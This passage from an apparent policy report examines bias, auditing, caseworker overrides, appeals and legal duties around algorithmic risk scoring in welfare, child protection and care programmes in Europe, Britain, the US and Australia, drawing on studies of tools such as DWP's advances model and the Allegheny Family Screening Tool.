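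A parliamentary answer from four weeks earlier gives a rather different impression. In *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026), the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals staff upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister Lilian Greenwood replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally true, since the advances model refers requests to an employee who decides on payment, and a case review is not formally a fraud investigation. But Greenwood gave none of the figures, which MPs would need to judge either system.

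Secrecy is the critics' strongest complaint. In its official record, DWP withholds the model's inputs, its training data and how often the department uses it. Officials say that disclosure would help people game the system. That is a fair reason to keep the exact inputs private but a poor one for withholding error rates for each group, which would be of little use to a fraudster. Big Brother Watch wants DWP to halt any tool with unexplained bias. The evidence does not require going that far if the alternative is to make everyone attend an appointment again, but a deadline for explaining each gap between groups would be reasonable.

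### Systems that nobody had tested

Other agencies have checked their systems less than Amsterdam or DWP. Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients with an algorithm that factored in their clothing and fluency in Dutch and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021.

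France's family benefits agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its risk model for bias. In October 2024, 15 organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the model before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm was a major factor in false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for using data on applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways.

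Agencies often say that they can't test for bias because they don't hold data on ethnicity or origin. An audit of Dutch student grants offers a partial solution. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and between 2012 and 2023 the national education agency used a risk score to help decide whose living arrangements to check. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, Holstege and colleagues (2025) studied the scores of more than 250,000 students without data on anyone's origin.

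Holstege and colleagues' tool sorts people into clusters with similar recorded traits and looks for clusters that the system treats differently from the rest. In this case it pointed to disparities, already known from other research, between students with a non-European migration background and students of Dutch origin. Someone still has to interpret the clusters. One might consist of young vocational students who live near their parents, and an analyst would have to find out who they are and whether their higher scores are justified. Holstege and colleagues also warn that searching many clusters for the largest difference will turn one up by chance, so the analyst has to confirm it on records that the search did not use.

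### What random checks would show

Even full data on the people whom a model selects can't show whether it selects them fairly. For that, an agency also has to check some claims at random. Suppose a model flags 10% of claims in group A and 5% in group B, and 20% of the flagged claims turn out to be wrong in both groups. These figures resemble DWP's result for non-UK nationals, whom the model referred about twice as often and with about the same accuracy. Two very different situations could produce them:

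| | Random checks find errors in 10% of claims in both groups | Random checks find errors in 10% of claims in A and 5% in B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims caught, A and B | 20% and 10% | 20% and 20% |
| Correct claims flagged, A and B | 8.9% and 4.4% | 8.9% and 4.2% |

In the first situation, the model subjects group A to twice as much scrutiny for no good reason. In the second, it catches wrong claims equally well in both groups, and group A's referral rate is higher because its error rate is higher. Honest people in group A are about twice as likely to be checked in both situations, even though the difference in error rates explains the gap in the second.

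With 1,000 random checks in each group, the agency could measure the difference in error rates to within about 2.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell the two situations apart. Around 1,800 people with correct claims would have to go through a check, but that burden would fall evenly across the groups.

Random checks also improve the next model. DWP trains its model on the outcomes of past requests for advances, and checking randomly chosen low-risk requests reveals cases that earlier versions missed.

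DWP already has part of what it needs, because it sends employees a mixture of randomly chosen low-risk and high-risk requests. It uses this sample to calculate that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection. But the department says the sample contains equal proportions of both kinds, so the model's success rate can't be more than twice the sample's. DWP must have adjusted the proportions or calculated something else. Schofield also told MPs that there is no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances. A properly weighted random sample could provide this measurement and, if large enough, separate estimates for each nationality and age group.

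An agency could use the same design to estimate how many people give up. Suppose it picks 10,000 claimants at random to review and leaves another 10,000 alone. Six months later, 8,300 of the first group and 9,000 of the second still receive the benefit. If reviewers ended 500 claims because the person wasn't entitled, at least 200 more people left after a review that had found no reason to remove them. The margin of error would be about 100 people either way. DWP reviewed more than a million claims in the first three years of its scheme, so a trial of this size would add relatively few.

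Selecting cases at random doesn't correct bias in the staff who check them. If staff read foreign claimants' bank statements more suspiciously, they will find more errors among those claimants even in a random sample. To measure this, an agency could have two officials independently assess some of the same files, one of them without seeing the claimant's name or nationality.

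## Caseworkers, appeals and legal duties

In most of these systems, a caseworker can depart from the system's recommendation, and someone who loses out may be able to appeal. Agencies describe both as safeguards, but either can widen or narrow a gap between groups.

Suppose a tool recommends investigating 40% of families in group A and 20% in group B. If caseworkers overturn a quarter of those recommendations in each group, they investigate 30% and 15%. The difference falls from 20 points to 15, but families in group A are still twice as likely to be investigated. If caseworkers instead overturn 10% of the recommendations in group A and 40% in group B, they investigate 36% and 12%, so families in group A are three times as likely to be investigated.

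### What the Allegheny tool scores

Researchers have studied this most closely in Allegheny County, which also built the eviction model described earlier. Since August 2016 its staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. (Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse, so the score makes no difference there.)

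Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain how it works. The model estimates the chance that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses birth records and the family's history with child protection, the courts, the jail and other county systems, but not race. Each child in the home gets a score from 1 to 20, and the call screener sees only the highest. What happens next depends on that score:

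| Highest score | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Above 17, with a child aged 16 or under | A high-risk notice, no number | Investigate, unless a supervisor approves dismissing the report |
| Below 11, with no child under 12 | A low-risk notice, no number | Dismiss, but the screener may investigate without approval |
| Anything else | The number | None |

The model predicts whether officials and a judge will remove a child from home, not whether the child will be harmed, so any racial bias in past removals would carry over into the scores, as with the staff labels in Amsterdam.

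### Racial gaps with and without the workers

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' real decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The county then told them that their data contained errors, such as several identity numbers for one child, and sent a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, re-ran everything. The corrected rates of investigation were:

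| | Black children | White children | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The middle row assumes that the county investigates every child the tool labels high risk. That is 58% of all the children, many more than the workers chose, so some of the larger gap could come from investigating more families. Based on the published counts, if the county had investigated only the 26% of children in the tool's top band, the rates would still have been 11.7 points apart (32.5% and 20.8%). The workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at both cutoffs, which makes the main finding more convincing.

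Another result changed with the new data. The original paper found the tool alone more accurate than the workers using it, at 51.0% against 46.5%. In the re-run, the workers were more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is better. They also point out that accuracy here means predicting removals from home, which isn't what the workers are trying to do.

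Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant to use the tool without people. They compared decisions on about 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the county introduced the tool. Beforehand, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterward, the gap shrank by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, which the county had decided to investigate by default, it shrank by 6 points, or 65%. The racial gap in removals within three months also fell by about half, although that estimate is less certain.

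Part of the change may have come from screeners finding white children they used to miss. The share of reports that screeners dismissed but that ended in a removal within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. The share that led to an investigation but no confirmed allegation fell by 18% for both groups.

One reason for caution is that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool. Another is that the overall gap dropped sharply in the first year and then partly returned, though the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. Stapleton and colleagues' figures also show almost no change, from 7.8 points to 7.1, perhaps because they cover fewer years and count children rather than reports.

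The two studies are still compatible, because they compare workers using the tool with different alternatives. The gap was smaller than the tool alone would have produced, and no larger than when workers made decisions without it.

For a time, a software fault showed screeners some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They found no evidence that overrides differed by race in a way that would have worsened existing disparities. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) attributes the racial gap that remained at most scores to the fault and to other features of the cases. More experienced screeners were no better at compensating for the errors.

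Studies elsewhere are mildly reassuring. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 4,681 reports, giving the score to some teams but not others. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced racial gaps in contact with child protection, mainly among low-risk children, but only 4% of the children in that agency's caseload were Black. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County and found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Eiermann (2024) compared 121 counties in eight states and found about 1% fewer confirmed cases of maltreatment after agencies adopted such tools, with the fall concentrated among low-risk, Black and Hispanic children. That study wasn't randomised, and fewer confirmed cases could mean fewer mistaken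 findings or more missed cases.

### Scores that caseworkers set aside

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses meeting transcripts to examine what staff do with a score, which outcome data can't show. The transcripts cover 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20. Those teams discussed each report before looking at its score, then made their final decision.

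The workers mostly kept to what they had already decided. When the score matched their decision, they noted this and continued. They treated middling scores as uninformative, and one worker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." When the score conflicted with their decision, they looked for information missing from the model. It used only historical records, so its score did not reflect the injury or the divorce described in the new report. In one case, the team dismissed a report that scored 19 because the county had already investigated the family's earlier problems.

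This was a mix of sound reasoning and guesswork. Staff had received three hours of training, and one admitted not having read the materials. Some assumed the score reflected parents' criminal records, which this model did not use.

The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions, and only two reports in which a score changed the outcome. In both, the team had meant to dismiss the report but acted on it because the score was high. If that pattern held more widely, scores would add investigations without removing any, and the added investigations would fall on whichever groups score highest. Two cases are far too few to establish the pattern, and the county was still new to the tool.

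The contrast with Allegheny suggests that the default action matters more than the score itself. Douglas County's staff could freely ignore a score, while Allegheny's needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a high one. An agency that wants a score to make decisions more consistent probably has to make the score somewhat harder to override, but this also makes the model's mistakes harder to correct.

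### Care hours without an override

Some care programmes have taken the decision away from the assessor. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to recommend how many hours of home care an older or disabled person needed. The state then adopted a formula that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

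The resulting litigation, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, revealed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, usually giving people with the condition too few hours. The state's supreme court upheld an order blocking the formula in 2017. The next year, a judge struck down the rule that established the formula because the state had not properly notified the public. Arkansas moved to a different assessment in 2019.

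Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court found that the formula relied on unreliable data and produced arbitrary results, which violated the participants' right to due process. The court required regular testing, understandable notices and a suitable representative to help each participant appeal. Idaho settled the following year and agreed to develop a replacement.

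Neither case depended on comparing groups. An audit by race or sex might well have missed the Arkansas error, because it affected people with particular diagnoses. A nurse who had met Dobbs could have seen that 32 hours was too few, but under the formula the nurse had no way to act on that.

Since November 2025, Australia has used an algorithm to set older people's level of funding for care at home, based on details of their health and circumstances that an assessor enters into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The algorithm is a set of rules rather than a statistical prediction, according to ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Early guidance said assessors would be able to override the result, but the government removed that option before the tool went live, Liao reports in the Aged Care Guide. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* dates that decision to the run-up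 to the 2024–25 budget. According to emails released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), the legal basis is that officials must classify people by methods laid down in the rules.

Some people received less support after the assessment than before it. A page by the opposition politician David Batt, *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, cites official figures of 989 requests for review in the tool's first five months, against 170 in all of 2024–25, or about 14 times as many per month. A new programme would generate some extra requests however good the tool was, and the count doesn't show how many complaints were justified. But the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among the problems that may be undermining the programme's aim of helping people stay at home.

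The rules have changed little so far, in spite of the pressure:

- In mid-2026 the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore human oversight, against the government's votes. The aged care minister promised a different solution, according to Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.
- The department then let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, but not overrule the result. Experts called this a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.
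- In October, when the Ombudsman criticised the system, the government expected to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, EconoTimes reports.
- In November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to allow overrides, according to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*.

An assessor who can change the answers but not the result has a reason to adjust the answers until the result looks right. This makes the records less reliable, much as inflated answers did in Los Angeles's homelessness interviews. Clients whose assessors know how to do this also get more care than others.

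The same dispute may arise over disability support. A 2024 amendment to the law on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme provides for a prescribed method of calculating budgets from a needs assessment. In 2025 the government chose a structured interview called I-CAN as the basis for that assessment.

### Why appeals correct errors unequally

Where staff can't correct a mistake, the person affected has to. To succeed, they must learn that there is something to contest, make the appeal, and win it. If k, a and w are the shares of wrongly refused people who get past each of these steps in turn, the share of errors that appeals correct is

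corrected = k × a × w

Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups are entitled to a benefit, and the agency wrongly refuses 200 in each. Recall is 80% in both groups, so the system satisfies equal opportunity. In group A, 80% of those refused understand the refusal, half of those who understand it appeal, and 60% of appeals succeed. In group B, the corresponding shares are 50%, 30% and 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
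|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 200 | 200 |
| Restored on appeal | 48 | 12 |
| Recall after appeals | 84.8% | 81.2% |

Appeals have helped both groups but created a gap between them. They also distort what the agency learns about its faults, because four-fifths of the corrected cases come from group A. An agency that relies on appeals to find faults will mostly find those that affect group A.

The first step often fails because people don't know about the score. In Allegheny County, families and their lawyers aren't allowed to see it, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. An American Civil Liberties Union analysis, reported by Youth Today, found that having used county mental health services could add up to three points to a child's score. Parents can't object to that increase if the score is withheld from them. WESA (2023) reported that one lawyer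 complained to the US Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care.

Even an ordinary refusal can be hard to understand. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that American officials handled nearly half of food aid denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. The figure includes faulty paperwork, so it doesn't mean that half of the people refused were eligible. Someone who gets no clear reason can't easily judge whether an appeal is worth making.

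Appeals also take time, and people without savings can't easily wait. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that US veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on disability benefit appeals as of 2017, and that about 7% died waiting. An online-only process, such as the one for South Africa's grant, adds another barrier.

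Some errors go uncontested. When a county wrongly leaves a family alone, the family has no reason to complain, and a neglected child can hardly do so. When places are scarce, a successful appeal may only shift the loss to an applicant who didn't appeal. Appeals are therefore a much better remedy for entitlements than for rationed services.

### What recipients think of automation

*Automatically disadvantaged* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, conducted by researchers at the institute and the Toulouse School of Economics. Respondents chose between a human decision on a benefits claim after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a quicker decision by AI with a 5–30% higher risk of a wrongful refusal. About a fifth of the American sample received benefits, and half of the main British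 sample received Universal Credit.

Many people would accept slightly less accuracy for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant than others. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients understood non-recipients' views better than non-recipients understood theirs. A department that consults the general public, or asks its own staff to imagine the claimant's view, will therefore tend to overestimate support among the people affected.

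Telling respondents that they could appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly. The reason is not clear from the surveys, but recipients may have good reason to place little value on a right that takes months and paperwork to use. The choices were hypothetical, so they are better evidence of the difference between the groups than of what claimants would do under financial pressure.

### AI that helps the official ask questions

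Agencies could reduce the need for appeals by making fewer mistakes in their initial decisions. Magesh and colleagues tested a language model for this purpose with Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, an official sends them follow-up questions. The model suggested topics and drafted questions, which the official could edit.

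Eight officials worked on past claims, using the model in some weeks but not in others. They produced 788 sets of questions, and the agency's quality reviewers compared drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight officials called the tool useful, but it saved an average of four seconds, which was indistinguishable from zero. Officials using it asked slightly more questions (4.3 instead of 3.8), but reviewers saw no clear improvement in quality. The reviewers tended to prefer the model's unedited drafts to the agency's original questions, by 54% to 31%. However, they also preferred the questions that officials in the control group wrote without the tool, by 56% to 26%, so the first result doesn't show that the tool helped. The unaided officials may have improved on the original questions because they had more time or knew they were being watched.

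The finding most relevant to fairness concerns two officials who said the model often helped them spot topics. Reviewers rated their unaided work below their colleagues', but the difference disappeared when they used the model. If this held up, a claimant's chances would depend less on which official handled the file. However, the finding rests on two people, and the trial assessed questions rather than decisions, so it can't show whether more claimants would get the right result. The model was also small enough to run on the agency's own secure system, and a current model might do better.

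### What the law requires

European, British and American law all regulate these systems, but mostly through procedure, and hardly any of it prescribes one of the statistical criteria.

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Providers must examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and the staff in charge must be able to disregard or override the output. Before using such a system, a public body must assess its impact on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer and how they can complain. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't specify a fairness criterion or a maximum gap between groups, so an agency could comply with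 equal recall, equal precision or neither. It also doesn't cover software that only applies rules written by people, so a tool like Australia's probably wouldn't be covered.

EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. It allows exceptions, including for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A system can also fall outside the rule if an official is involved in the decision, which is how the Austrian employment service won its case. But in the *SCHUFA* ruling of 2023, the EU's top court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a system may still fall under the rule if an official almost always follows its score. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions, provided that people can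 learn of them, contest them and get a human to intervene. These rules protect individuals, and a system could comply with them however large the gap between groups.

Discrimination law comes closest to a statistical criterion. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the agency can't show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The criterion this test resembles depends on whom a court compares. In the earlier example of two groups of 500, the agency selected 40% of group A and 20% of group B, while recall was 60% in both. If the court compares all applicants, as statistical parity does, group B is at a disadvantage. If it compares only applicants in need, as equal opportunity does, neither group is at a disadvantage. The agency may be able to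 justify a gap under either comparison, so the law doesn't strictly require either criterion.

The same Act requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. They must investigate, but the duty doesn't require a particular result. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached it by never checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. That ruling makes it risky for a department to say it has too little data to check for bias, as DWP has said about ethnicity in its model for benefit advances.

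In the United States, constitutional due process gives people a right to notice and a hearing when the state takes away a benefit they are entitled to. Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the cost to the government. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency can't know the risk of error without measuring it, so adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process. Their argument is persuasive, particularly because relying on a few plaintiffs to expose errors has the same weakness as relying on appeals. But it concerns how often the system is wrong, and would not by itself require equal error rates across groups.

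Federal protection against unequal effects is weaker. The Constitution forbids intentional discrimination, and private plaintiffs who sue over race under the main civil rights law for federally funded programmes must also prove intent. Now that the Justice Department's rules on unequal effects are gone, a racial gap in selection or recall will seldom be enough to win a case. Disability law offers more protection, because public bodies must make reasonable changes to give disabled people equal access.

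In April 2025, White House memo M-25-21 directed federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it, and offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memo covers decisions about federal benefits but sets no fairness criterion, and it does not directly bind the states and counties that run unemployment insurance, food aid and child protection.
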